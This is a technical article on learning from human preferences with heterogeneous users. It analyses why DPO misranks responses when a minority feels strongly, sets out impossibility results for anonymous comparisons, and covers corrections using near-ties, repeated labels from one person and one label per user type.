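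A policy can also be badly wrong with a distortion close to 1. If we rescale the offended minority's rewards so that −10 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, then $\kappa=11$, and the average utility is 0.955 for $y_1$ and 0.900 for $y_2$. Without a KL penalty, both DPO and NLHF always choose $y_2$. Their distortion is only 1.06, but a tenth of users always get a response they find offensive.

The ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale, which we can't infer from users' choices. If everyone values two responses at 0.1 and 0.2, choosing the worse one gives a distortion of 2. Raising both values by 0.7, to 0.8 and 0.9, changes neither the users' choices nor the optimal policy, but it lowers the distortion to 1.125.

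## What anonymous comparisons can and cannot identify

DPO and NLHF can both settle on the wrong response no matter how much data they have. A better loss could fix this only if the data contained enough information to identify the right response, which anonymous comparisons often lack. Suppose a developer collects comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$ from one of two populations. In the first, the familiar one with an offended minority, 90% of users favor $y_2$ by 0.5 points of reward and 10% favor $y_1$ by 10.5. In the second, everyone favors $y_2$ by 0.242. The last column assumes $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy.

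| Population | Average lead of $y_2$ | Win rate of $y_2$ | Optimal probability of $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% favor it by 0.5, 10% oppose it by 10.5 | −0.6 | 56.0% | 0.25% |
| Everyone favors it by 0.242 | +0.242 | 56.0% | 92% |

In both populations, each label has the same 56.0% chance of favoring $y_2$, so any given dataset is as likely under one population as under the other. Any training method will therefore treat them alike. DPO gives $y_2$ about 92% of the time, which is optimal for the second population and badly wrong for the first. A method that got the first population right would fail on the second. Anonymous comparisons of this pair cannot identify the average lead.

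The stronger users' preferences can be, the less precisely the win rate determines their average lead. If no user's lead exceeds 1 point in either direction, a win rate of 56.0% means that the average lead is between 0.24 and 0.28. If leads can reach 3 points, the range is −0.01 to 0.72, so even the sign is uncertain. If they can reach 10.5 points, the range is −2.6 to 4.3. The average is −2.6 when 39% of users oppose $y_2$ by 10.5 points and the rest favor it by about 2.5.

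### No sample size is enough

Shirali and colleagues prove a general impossibility result about ranking responses by average reward. They call this ranking learnable if there is an algorithm and an $\epsilon>0$ such that, whatever the users' rewards, the algorithm finds the right ranking from $m$ comparisons with probability at least $\epsilon$ above chance. The sample size $m$ may depend on $\epsilon$ and on the average reward, but not on how individual users' rewards vary around the average. The algorithm may therefore need more data when two responses have similar average rewards, but not merely because a few users feel very strongly.

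According to their proposition, the ranking cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two responses and two user types. This holds for any choice model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards, including Bradley-Terry.

The simplest of their proofs starts with any population and a number $\gamma>1$. It adds users who are indifferent between all responses until they make up a share $1-1/\gamma$ of the total, and multiplies everyone else's rewards by $\gamma$. The original users are now a share $1/\gamma$ of the population, but their rewards are $\gamma$ times as large, so every average reward stays the same. The indifferent users choose at random, which brings every win rate to within $1/(2\gamma)$ of one half. The table applies this to a population in which everyone prefers the same response by 1 point. Its last column gives how many comparisons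 it takes for the win rate to be two standard errors from 50%.

| $\gamma$ | Users who care | Their lead | Average lead | Win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 19 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 55.0% | 400 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 50.5% | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 50.05% | 4,000,000 |

Because $m$ can depend only on the average, it is the same in every row. For large enough $\gamma$, a dataset of $m$ comparisons is almost indistinguishable from $m$ coin flips, so the algorithm would have to output the right ranking with above-chance probability even when its data are coin flips. The same argument applies to a population with any ranking, so the algorithm would have to output every possible ranking with above-chance probability when given coin flips, which is impossible because these probabilities would add up to more than one.

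This proof does not rule out a consistent method. In every row of the table, the better response wins more than half the time, so a majority count would eventually find it. The proof shows only that nobody can say in advance how many comparisons this will take. Consistency is a weaker requirement because it allows that number to differ between populations. The two populations with a 56.0% win rate do rule out a consistent method, because their data are the same at every sample size.

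For three or more responses, Shirali and colleagues also give a proof based on Arrow's theorem about voting. The theorem implies that a single voter decides the outcome of any voting rule that treats all options alike, ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two, and never produces a cycle. Running a learning algorithm separately on each pair gives a rule that meets the first two conditions. If the algorithm almost always recovered the order of the averages, the rule would almost never produce a cycle, and by a robust version of the theorem it would be almost a dictatorship. Ranking by averages is far from a dictatorship, so the algorithm must fail with at least some fixed probability.

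### Earlier versions and possible ways out

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2023 for people who always choose the response they prefer. In one of their populations, half of the users favor response $b$ over $a$ by 3 and the other half favor $a$ by 1. In the other, half favor $b$ by 1 and half favor $a$ by 3. Response $b$ wins half the time in both populations, but its average lead is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. If users instead made noisy choices following the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates would distinguish the two populations, because $b$ would win 61% of comparisons in the first and 39% in the second.

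Noise doesn't help in general, however. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that with only two Bradley-Terry annotators and unlimited data, any algorithm's estimate of the average reward can be arbitrarily far off. Shirali and colleagues use a construction inspired by theirs. Two equally common types choose a response over another with probabilities $\frac23+\delta$ and $\frac23-\delta$. The win rate is $\frac23$ whatever $\delta$ is, but the average lead is

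$$\frac12\log\frac{\frac49-\delta^2}{\frac19-\delta^2}.$$

This is 0.69 when the types agree, 2.5 when $\delta=0.33$, and unbounded as $\delta$ approaches $\frac13$ and the first type becomes certain.

More responses can help, because each new one adds a win rate against every earlier response. With two types, the unknowns are two rewards for each response after the first, plus one number for the types' shares. Four responses give seven unknowns but only six win rates, while five give nine unknowns and ten win rates. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem does not contradict 2022 work by Zhang and colleagues, which identifies such mixtures when there are enough responses.

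But this approach needs a limit on the number of types. Suppose half the population consists of two types who together choose $y_1$ two thirds of the time, and among them $y_1$ leads by 2.5 on average. The other half consists of two types who together choose $y_2$ two thirds of the time, and among them $y_2$ leads by 0.69 on average. Each response then wins half of the comparisons, although $y_1$ leads by 0.9 on average across the whole population. Shirali and colleagues extend this example to any number of responses by adding types for every possible ordering. All win rates are then 50%, and any of the responses could have the highest average.

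Limiting how strong preferences can be reduces the harm but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Gölz and colleagues show this for utilities between 0 and 1. In an example of their construction with $\kappa=10$, 4.8% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 95.2% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. Every win rate is 50%, so no method can tell which response is special, even though its average utility is five times that of any other. The lower bound $\rho$ on distortion comes from this construction.

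### Near-ties reveal the average

The constructions so far all include users with strong preferences between the responses they compare. When every user's lead is small, the win rate reflects the average lead, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. A developer could try to create such comparisons by showing people two nearly identical responses. Even someone who finds crude language offensive might have only a slight preference between two responses that differ a little in crudeness.

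This works if rewards are linear in known features. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of measurable features of a response, such as its length and formality, and let type $u$ have reward $r_u(x,y)=\theta_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where the vector $\theta_u$ holds the type's weights. The average reward is then $\bar\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with $\bar\theta=\sum_u w_u\theta_u$. If two responses differ by $d\,v$, where $v$ is a direction in feature space and $d$ a distance, the population win rate is

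$$P(d)=\sum_u w_u\,\sigma\big(d\,\theta_u\cdot v\big).$$

The slope of the logistic function at zero is $\frac14$, so differentiating at $d=0$ gives

$$P'(0)=\sum_u w_u\cdot\frac14\,\theta_u\cdot v=\frac14\,\bar\theta\cdot v.$$

The average weight in direction $v$ is therefore four times the slope of the win rate at zero. A developer who measures this slope for every feature can calculate $\bar\theta$ without knowing who gave which label. This gives the average reward of every response, including responses in pairs about which users feel strongly.

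This derivation does not come from a published paper, but *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves a stronger result for the multinomial logit model, which economists use for choices among several products. Small variations in product characteristics are enough to identify the whole distribution of the weights consumers place on them. Pairwise comparisons can't identify the whole distribution, because two equal groups with opposite tastes produce the same 50% win rates as users who are all indifferent. That ambiguity does not affect the average, but recovering the full distribution would take richer data, such as choices among three responses.

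Near-ties separate the two populations from the start of this section. Suppose $y_2$ differs from $y_1$ only in being one unit cruder. In the first population, 90% of users have a weight of 0.5 on crudeness and 10% have a weight of −10.5. In the second, everyone has a weight of 0.242. The estimate in the table is $4(P-\frac12)/d$, and the last column is the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1.

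| Difference in crudeness, $d$ | Cruder response wins, first population | Cruder response wins, second population | Estimated average weight, first population | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 56.0% | +0.24 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 53.0% | +0.05 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% | −0.33 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 48.7% | 50.6% | −0.51 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 49.85% | 50.06% | −0.60 | 4,000,000 |

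The populations are indistinguishable at a distance of 1. At 0.2, the majority vote in the first population already favors the less crude response, and at 0.01 the estimate reaches the true average of −0.6.

This is compatible with the impossibility result. With only two fixed responses, there are no near-ties to compare, so the average remains unidentifiable. With a continuous range of responses and linear rewards, the average is identifiable but still not learnable by the definition above. Multiplying a share $1/\gamma$ of users' weights by $\gamma$ leaves the slope at zero unchanged, but the win rate bends away from that slope $\gamma$ times sooner. The responses must therefore be $\gamma$ times closer together, which takes about $\gamma^2$ times as many comparisons. Some sample size is enough for each population, but no single size is enough for all populations with the same average.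 A developer who knows an upper limit on users' weights can calculate a sufficient size.

Linearity is not essential either. Suppose a chain of intermediate responses leads from $y_1$ to $y_2$ in steps so small that nobody has a strong preference between neighbors. The average lead at each step is then about four times the amount by which the win rate exceeds one half, and these leads add up to the average lead of $y_2$ over $y_1$. The steps were too large for this approximation in the earlier chain, where each response narrowly beat the one before while average utility fell.

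### Why near-ties are hard to use

The first obstacle is the number of comparisons needed. Moving the responses closer together reduces the bias from the bend in the curve but makes the preference harder to detect. Even with the spacing that best balances these effects at each sample size, halving the error of this simple estimator takes about eight times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four. The figures in the table are also for a single feature, and a developer would need enough variation in every feature that matters.

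Developers also have reasons to avoid near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues propose a training loss that gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset, on the grounds that a near-copy adds little information about preferences. This stops the learned reward from changing much when someone adds near-copies to the data. But when users differ, comparing a near-copy with the original gives information about the average that comparisons between dissimilar responses don't.

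A more basic problem is that people may not answer near-ties as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Someone who can't see a difference might choose at random or fall back on a rule, such as picking the longer response. Suppose users in the crudeness example choose at random whenever their preferred response leads by less than 0.2. At a distance of 0.1, the majority guesses while the minority still answers as before, and the estimated average weight is −0.96 instead of −0.51. At 0.01, everyone guesses and the estimate is zero. A tie-breaking rule would be worse. If people pick the longer response whenever they can't otherwise decide, the slope for length measures this habit, and the developer would mistake it for how much they value length.

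Language also doesn't always allow small steps. For example, any series of edits that introduces a slur must include a step that matters a great deal to some users. If offense begins only at that step, we can't learn about it from comparisons of mildly crude responses. The method is therefore more plausible for qualities that vary by degree, such as length, than for the kind of content in the offended-minority example.

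### Lasting disagreement or forced choices?

Near-ties are also where people are most likely to have no preference, yet the usual interface makes them choose. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what developers can learn about a disagreement from different answer formats. Their model doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, or even that people have rewards. A person may prefer the first response (+1), prefer the second (−1), or have no answer (0), which covers ties, refusals and responses the person can't compare. The probabilities of these outcomes depend on the person's lasting type.

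Three quantities describe a pair of responses. The average of these scores over everyone is $\mu$. The variance between people in their own average scores is $\tau$, which measures lasting disagreement. The share of answers with no preference is $\alpha$. When people without a preference have to choose, the model assumes that they flip a fair coin. The first response then wins with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous forced choices identify $\mu$. They reveal nothing more about the other two than

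$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2,$$

and every combination within these limits is possible. A 50% win rate could come from people who all waver between the responses ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), from two equal camps that never waver ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$), or from people who all have no preference ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$). A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalize the model in the second and ask a better question in the third, but the data would look the same.

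Asking the same person the same question twice identifies $\tau$, which equals the covariance between the two answers. Equivalently, $\tau/2$ is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person gives different answers. In the population with the offended minority, these rates are 49.3% and 42.3%. If everyone favors $y_2$ by 0.242, both rates are 49.3%. Repeated questions can therefore distinguish these two populations, while anonymous labels cannot. If the two rates are equal and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, everyone has the same lead and the win rate gives the average lead correctly.

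Letting people abstain identifies $\alpha$ and repeated forced choices identify $\tau$. Neither format identifies both, so a developer who wants all three quantities has to use the two together. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tried to sort pairs into the three cases using 512 ordinary labels per pair, up to 64 repeated questions and up to 64 questions with an option to abstain. They succeeded reliably only when they combined all the formats. Their theoretical guarantee requires far more data, about 36,000 ordinary labels, 9,000 repeated questions and 570 questions with an option to abstain for 95% confidence on a single pair with the differences they simulated. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so in practice a model would have to pool information across similar pairs.

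The assumption that people without a preference choose as if flipping a fair coin matters even for $\mu$. Suppose 30% of people have no preference and the rest split evenly. If those without a preference pick the longer response 70% of the time, it wins 56% of comparisons even though real preferences are evenly split. Repeating questions has a different weakness, because the method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type. Someone who guesses the first time and repeats the guess from memory looks like someone with a firm opinion. Even when people consistently disagree, they may have read the instructions differently rather than hold different values.

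Repeated answers reveal much more about whether users differ than about how strongly they feel. If the offended minority's reward for $y_2$ were −3 instead of −10, the right response would change, but the win rate would hardly move, and the rate at which people contradict themselves would rise only from 42.3% to 42.9%.

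## Two comparisons from the same person: correcting DPO for variance

Shirali and colleagues correct DPO using pairs of labels from the same person. They need to know only that one person gave both labels, not who that person is or what type they belong to. A developer could collect these pairs by giving each annotator a random ID and asking for at least two labels.

Some existing datasets have these links. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that PRISM has over 1,500 annotators with demographic information and value profiles, while HH-RLHF relied on about 115 annotators and does not release who labeled each sample. Platforms that collect votes from the public have many users but little data on each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than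 three per user on average.

### Adding the variance to the likelihood

Let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s lead of $y_2$ over $y_1$, and let $m$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of this lead across users. DPO treats the win rate as $\sigma(m)$. To improve on this, expand each type's choice probability around the average lead:

$$\sigma(\Delta_u)\approx\sigma(m)+\sigma'(m)\,(\Delta_u-m)+\tfrac12\sigma''(m)\,(\Delta_u-m)^2.$$

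When we average over users, the middle term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. The last term leaves the variance:

$$P(y_2\succ y_1)\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to the lead, so the new term moves the predicted win rate towards 50%, as disagreement usually does.

Now let $h$ be the lead of $y_2$ over $y_1$ in the policy's induced reward. For the optimal policy $h=m$, so Shirali and colleagues replace DPO's predicted win rate $\sigma(h)$ with

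$$\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

and maximize the likelihood of the labels as before. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, not the share of people without a preference. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO, and the expansion suggests $\alpha=1$. They call the method first-order corrected DPO, because it adds the first term of the expansion that does not vanish. If $\alpha V$ exceeds 16, the corrected "probability" can fall below zero, where it has no logarithm. Their loss avoids this by replacing any value below a small positive number with that number.

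The correction can bring DPO's learned lead close to the average. For the two equally common types with leads of 1 and 5, the average is 3, but DPO learns 1.83. The variance is 4, and solving the corrected formula with $\alpha=1$ gives 2.92. (This figure and the other single-pair estimates below are new calculations, not results from the paper.) When leads are small, symmetric disagreement multiplies the learned lead by about $1-V/4$. The correction divides it by about $1-\alpha V/4$, so setting $\alpha=1$ undoes the shrinkage.

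### Why anonymous labels don't reveal the variance

To use the formula, a developer has to know $V$. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can estimate it consistently from anonymous labels. Consider any loss for this purpose. For a given pair of responses, it assigns a candidate variance $v$ one penalty, $\ell_2(v)$, if the label favors $y_2$, and another, $\ell_1(v)$, if it favors $y_1$. Neither penalty can depend on the user's type, because the data don't include it. If $P$ is the win rate of $y_2$, the expected loss is

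$$P\,\ell_2(v)+(1-P)\,\ell_1(v).$$

The value of $v$ that minimizes this depends on the population only through $P$, but populations with the same win rate can have different variances. Of the two populations where $y_2$ wins 56.0% of the time, the one where a minority finds $y_2$ offensive has a variance of 10.9, and the one where everyone favors $y_2$ by 0.242 has a variance of zero. Their anonymous data have the same distribution, so other kinds of estimator also fail on this pair.

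Near-ties can reveal the average when rewards are linear, but they don't reveal the variance, because two equal groups with opposite tastes produce the same win rates as users who are all indifferent.

Statisticians face the same problem when they have only one measurement per person. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) notes that in a normal linear mixed model with a single observation per cluster, the random effect and the error are completely confounded. If a clinic measures each patient's kidney function only once, it can't separate differences between patients from measurement error. A second measurement of each patient makes this possible, as does a second label from each person when the data are preferences.

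### Estimating the variance from two labels

Shirali and colleagues start with a dataset in which each entry contains two comparisons by the same person, possibly on different prompts. Let $o=1$ if the person chose $y_2$ in one comparison, and $o'=1$ if they chose $y_2'$ in the other. The researchers train a model $J$ to predict the product $o\cdot o'$, which is 1 only if both are 1. If a person's labels are independent given their type, $J$ converges to

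$$\mathbb E_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\,\sigma(\Delta'_u)\big],$$

where $\Delta'_u$ is the type's lead in the other comparison.

They then apply $J$ to the same pair twice. Let $J_1$ be the predicted probability that a person chooses $y_2$ both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they choose $y_2$ and then $y_1$. Take the medium summary as $y_2$ and the short one as $y_1$ in the three-summaries example. Two thirds of users favor medium by 1 point and one third favor short by 3, so $J_1=0.357$ and $J_2=0.146$. Their sum is the win rate, 0.503. The variance of the types' choice probabilities is then

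$$\mathrm{Var}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big]=J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2=0.104.$$

This is a quarter of the lasting disagreement $\tau$ defined by Saravanan and colleagues, who score choices as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

The correction needs the variance of leads, not of probabilities. Near the average, a small change in a type's lead changes its choice probability by $\sigma'(m)$ times as much, which gives

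$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(m)^2}.$$

The average lead $m$ is unknown, so the method uses the policy's current lead $h$ in its place. Even with the correct $m$ and a perfect joint model, the formula can be far off, because it treats the logistic curve as a straight line across all the types' leads:

| Pair | Average lead | Exact variance | Variance from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
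| Two types with leads of 1 and 5 | 3 | 4 | 8.4 |
| Medium over short | −0.33 | 3.56 | 1.76 |
| Offensive response over the other | −0.6 | 10.9 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the minority's lead of −10.5 lies where the curve is flat. The minority's choice probability is close to zero, as it would be with a lead of −5, so the formula misses most of the variance. In the first row, the curve is much flatter at the average lead of 3 than at 1, and dividing by the small slope at 3 makes the estimated variance too large.

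Shirali and colleagues justify the formula by noting that its error involves third and higher powers of the types' deviations from the average. The correction to the win rate ignores these terms too. Both steps are therefore accurate when deviations are small, but DPO then does fairly well without a correction.

### What the joint model assumes

If people remember their first answer, the assumption that a person's labels are independent given their type can fail. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two responses and chooses at random, but one person in five repeats their first choice from memory. The probability of choosing $y_2$ twice is then 0.30 instead of 0.25, and the formula gives a variance of 0.8 even though everyone has the same preferences.

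Waiting between questions should reduce this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. So people don't simply repeat their earlier answers after a few days. But the 68% doesn't show whether the participants differed from each other. If they all had the same 80% chance of preferring a particular response in each pair, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. Finding out would require comparing this figure with how often different participants agreed. A delay also gives people time to change their minds, which the method would count as noise.

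Shirali and colleagues don't need to ask anyone the same question twice, because they train $J$ on comparisons that may involve different prompts. If people who choose long answers to one prompt tend to choose long answers to another, the model can learn this pattern and use it to predict what would happen if someone judged the same pair twice. This assumes that the model generalizes to repeated pairs, which its training data may not contain. Training also doesn't guarantee that its predictions are coherent. The model could predict a $J_1$ smaller than the square of the win rate, which would imply a negative variance.

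The formula also magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in its numerator changes $V$ by 0.16 if the average lead is zero, but by 4.9 if the lead is 3, because the slope there is small. Some of the error is systematic. Saravanan and colleagues show that subtracting the square of a win rate computed from $n$ separate anonymous labels gives an estimate of $\tau$ that is too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n$ on average, where $\mu$ is the average score. With 20 labels on an evenly split pair, this would lower $V$ by 0.2, though the bias is simple to correct.

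### The circle experiment

Shirali and colleagues tested the method on their circular toy problem, where DPO favored the middle responses over the outer ones. Each type's reward falls linearly with distance from its favorite response until it reaches zero. The researchers used a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, sampled prompts and responses uniformly, and generated many Bradley-Terry labels. They also trained a joint model to estimate the variance, so the experiment tests both the variance estimate and the corrected formula.

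With $\alpha=1$, the corrected policy already favors the outer responses. Larger values of $\alpha$ strengthen this effect and bring the policy closer to the optimal one. Shirali and colleagues also tried their consistent loss, which requires a label from every type. It produced a policy close to the optimal one.

This shows that paired labels can correct a wrong ranking, at least on a small problem with plenty of data. It is less clear how a developer would choose $\alpha$. Values above 1 may have helped because the formula underestimated the variance. It does so for medium against short, where doubling $\alpha$ would roughly make up for the error. In other cases the formula overestimates the variance, so the best $\alpha$ would depend on the population. The researchers could see which value worked because they knew the true rewards, but a developer wouldn't know them. The researchers didn't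 try the correction on a language model.

### Medium against short

Medium's average lead over short is −0.33, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO trained on this pair alone learns a lead of +0.01. Correcting with the exact variance of 3.56 and $\alpha=1$ moves the lead to +0.11, further from the true average. The formula's variance of 1.76 gives +0.02, which is closer than +0.11 only because the correction is weaker.

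This happens even though the corrected formula approximates the win rate much better. At the true average lead of −0.33, DPO's formula predicts that medium wins 41.7% of the time, and the corrected formula predicts 48.9%. The actual figure is 50.3%. The remaining error of 1.4 percentage points is small, but it puts the prediction on the wrong side of 50%. The corrected formula can produce a win rate above 50% here only if medium's lead is positive, so fitting it to the labels gives a lead of +0.11.

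The cause is skewness, because the minority who oppose medium feel more strongly than the majority who favor it. The variance measures how far users' leads spread around the average, but not whether the extreme users are for or against medium.

Rewriting the corrected formula shows when it can reverse a majority:

$$\sigma(h)+\frac\alpha2\,\sigma''(h)\,V-\frac12=\frac12\tanh\Big(\frac h2\Big)\big[1-\alpha V\sigma'(h)\big].$$

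The slope $\sigma'(h)$ is at most $\frac14$, so the bracket is positive if $\alpha V$ is below 4. The predicted win rate is then above one half exactly when $h$ is positive, so on a single pair the correction can increase the lead of the majority's choice but never reverse it. This is right if disagreement is symmetric, because the majority then prefers the response with the higher average reward. But in the case of the offended minority, using the formula's variance of 0.67 raises the offensive response's lead from +0.24 to +0.29, when it should be −0.6.

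If $\alpha V$ is above 4, reversal becomes possible, but the answer may not be unique. With the exact variance of 10.9 in the same case, leads of −1.98, −0.14 and +2.37 all reproduce the 56.0% win rate perfectly, so the loss has three equally good minima and the result depends on where training starts. From the reference policy, where the lead is zero, small gradient steps would reach −0.14, which gives the right ranking but only about a quarter of the true lead.

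The circle experiment did reverse DPO's ranking. Some pairs may have had an $\alpha V$ large enough to reverse it, or fitting one policy to many pairs with different variances may have changed the ranking. The published results include the learned policies but not the estimated variances, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Two labels cannot reveal skewness

A better formula for the variance would not make the method consistent. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) considers individuals who each have their own probability of a yes, and shows that $t$ yes-or-no outcomes per individual reveal only the first $t$ moments of these probabilities. Two labels per person on one pair therefore reveal the mean and variance of the choice probabilities, but not their skewness. The table compares the users in the summaries example with a population that is skewed the other way:

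| | Original users | Users with the opposite skew |
|---|---|---|
| Favor medium | 2/3, by 1 | 1/3, by 3.15 |
| Favor short | 1/3, by 3 | 2/3, by 0.97 |
| Average lead of medium | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| Choose medium twice | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Choose short twice | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Choose each once | 29.2% | 29.2% |

The right policy favors short for the first population and medium for the second, but two labels per person have the same distribution in both. No loss that uses only these labels can therefore be consistent for both populations, so first-order corrected DPO is an improved approximation rather than a consistent method.

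A third label per person would distinguish the two populations, because a person chooses medium three times in a row with probability 26.1% in the first and 30.8% in the second. But Aiyer and Shao prove that for any fixed number of labels per person, another pair of populations produces identical data and has average leads of opposite sign. The leads for which this can happen shrink exponentially as the number of labels per person grows. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same known $\kappa$, on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels per person on the same pair are necessary and sufficient to rank responses whose average utilities differ by at least $\varepsilon$.

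The proof depends on how closely a polynomial of degree $d$ can approximate the log-odds as a function of the choice probability, where $d$ is the number of labels per person. A second label adds a quadratic term to the straight line, but this doesn't improve the worst-case fit because the log-odds curve is antisymmetric around 50%. The second label therefore doesn't reduce the smallest difference in average utility that a method can be sure to rank correctly. It helps only if we know something else about the population, such as that disagreement is roughly symmetric.

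With more labels, a developer can estimate the average lead without going through the variance. One of the estimators that Aiyer and Shao analyze replaces a person's $W$ choices of $y_2$ out of $d$ with

$$H_W-H_{d-W},\qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k,\quad H_0=0,$$

and averages the result over people. (With rewards that already include $\kappa$, no further scaling is needed.) The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. For medium against short, its expected value is +0.01 with two labels per person, −0.004 with three and −0.16 with ten, compared with the true −0.33.

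Aiyer and Shao also give a randomized version that asks most people for only one or two comparisons and a few people for many more. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person. But the people who answer many times must still judge the same pair afresh each time, which is much harder to arrange than two labels from one annotator.

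## One label from every user type: a consistent loss and its cost

Repeated labels from the same person narrow down the average lead, but no fixed number of them determines its sign for every population. A developer who knows each annotator's type can do better with one label per person. Shirali and colleagues consider $n$ equally common types and a dataset in which one member of each type labels every pair of responses. With these data, a direct loss can be consistent, but only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree.

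### Unanimous labels add up the rewards

As before, $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s lead of $y_2$ over $y_1$, $m$ is the average lead, and $h$ is the lead in the policy's induced reward. If the annotators choose independently, all of them pick $y_2$ with probability $\prod_u\sigma(\Delta_u)$ and all of them pick $y_1$ with probability $\prod_u\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. For the logistic function, $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$, so

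$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }y_2)}{P(\text{all choose }y_1)}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}=e^{nm}.$$

Unanimity multiplies the types' odds instead of averaging their choice probabilities, and multiplying odds adds rewards exactly, however large they are.

Among unanimous pairs, then, $y_2$ wins with probability $\sigma(nm)$. Since $h=m$ for the optimal policy, the loss that fits these pairs is

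$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(nh) & \text{if every type chose }y_2,\\ -\log\sigma(-nh) & \text{if every type chose }y_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is ordinary DPO on the unanimous pairs, with the margin multiplied by $n$. Shirali and colleagues prove that this loss is consistent when people follow the Bradley-Terry model. The last line of their proof omits the factor $n$, but the loss includes it. Leaving the factor out would make the learned leads $n$ times too large, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by $n$.

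In the three-summaries example, types A and C each favor the medium summary over the short one by 1 point, and type B favors the short one by 3. All three choose medium 2.5% of the time and short 6.9% of the time. Short therefore wins 73.1% of the pairs on which all three agree. The log-odds of medium in those pairs are −1, and dividing by three gives medium's true average lead over short, −0.33 points.

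The method depends on having one annotator of each type, because filtering for agreement alone does not correct for differences between users. If the developer instead asks three people at random and keeps the pairs on which they agree, the chance that all three choose medium is the cube of its 50.3% win rate, and medium wins 51% of the unanimous pairs. Dividing the log-odds by three gives a lead of +0.01, the same as DPO learns from the individual labels.

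Each group also has to be a real type, meaning that its members share a reward. If a developer split the population with the offended minority into two groups by a trait unrelated to the disagreement, $y_2$ would win 56.0% of comparisons in each group. Training with the loss would then produce a lead of +0.24, again matching DPO, even though the average lead is −0.6. Demographic groups are easy to recruit, but they help only to the extent that they separate people with different rewards.

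This is not the only consistent loss. With $s=\sigma(h)$, Shirali and colleagues give a second one, which charges a unanimous vote for $y_2$

$$-s-\int_1^s\Big(\frac1t-1\Big)^n dt,$$

charges the same expression with $1-s$ in place of $s$ for a unanimous vote for $y_1$, and also ignores disagreement. For $n=1$ both losses reduce to DPO's, apart from a constant. They have the same minimum but behave differently on the way there. When the policy strongly favors the response that everyone rejected, the gradient of the first loss with respect to $h$ never exceeds $n$, while the gradient of the second grows exponentially with the size of the mistaken lead. A few mislabeled pairs could therefore disrupt training with the second loss much more.

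### What the discarded labels cost

If $n$ types are all indifferent between two responses, they agree with probability $2^{1-n}$, so each additional type halves the share of pairs that the loss can use. Strong disagreement lowers that share further. In the summaries example, the loss can use 9.4% of the short–medium pairs but only 1.8% of the short–long pairs, where type A favors long by 4 points, type B favors short by 4 and type C is indifferent.

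The share of surviving pairs exaggerates the cost, though, because each survivor is unusually informative. Its odds depend on the sum of the leads, which is $n$ times the average. A fairer measure is how many labels the loss needs, on a single pair, to estimate the average lead as precisely as someone who estimates each type's lead separately and then averages. For indifferent types this ratio works out at $2^{n-1}/n$. (The paper doesn't contain this comparison. It follows from the standard errors of the two estimates.)

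| Number of types | Pairs the loss can use | Labels needed, relative to separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 51 |

With two indifferent types, throwing away half the pairs costs nothing. With ten, it makes the method impractical.

The same calculation gives a ratio of 1.7 for short against medium and 1.9 for short against long, although the loss discards more than 90% of the pairs in both cases. Separate estimates also need many labels there, because a type with a lead of 4 picks its less preferred response only 1.8% of the time, and so small a share is hard to measure. The loss still needs about 200 rounds of labeling, or 600 labels, to collect the roughly 19 unanimous votes it takes to favor short over medium by two standard errors.

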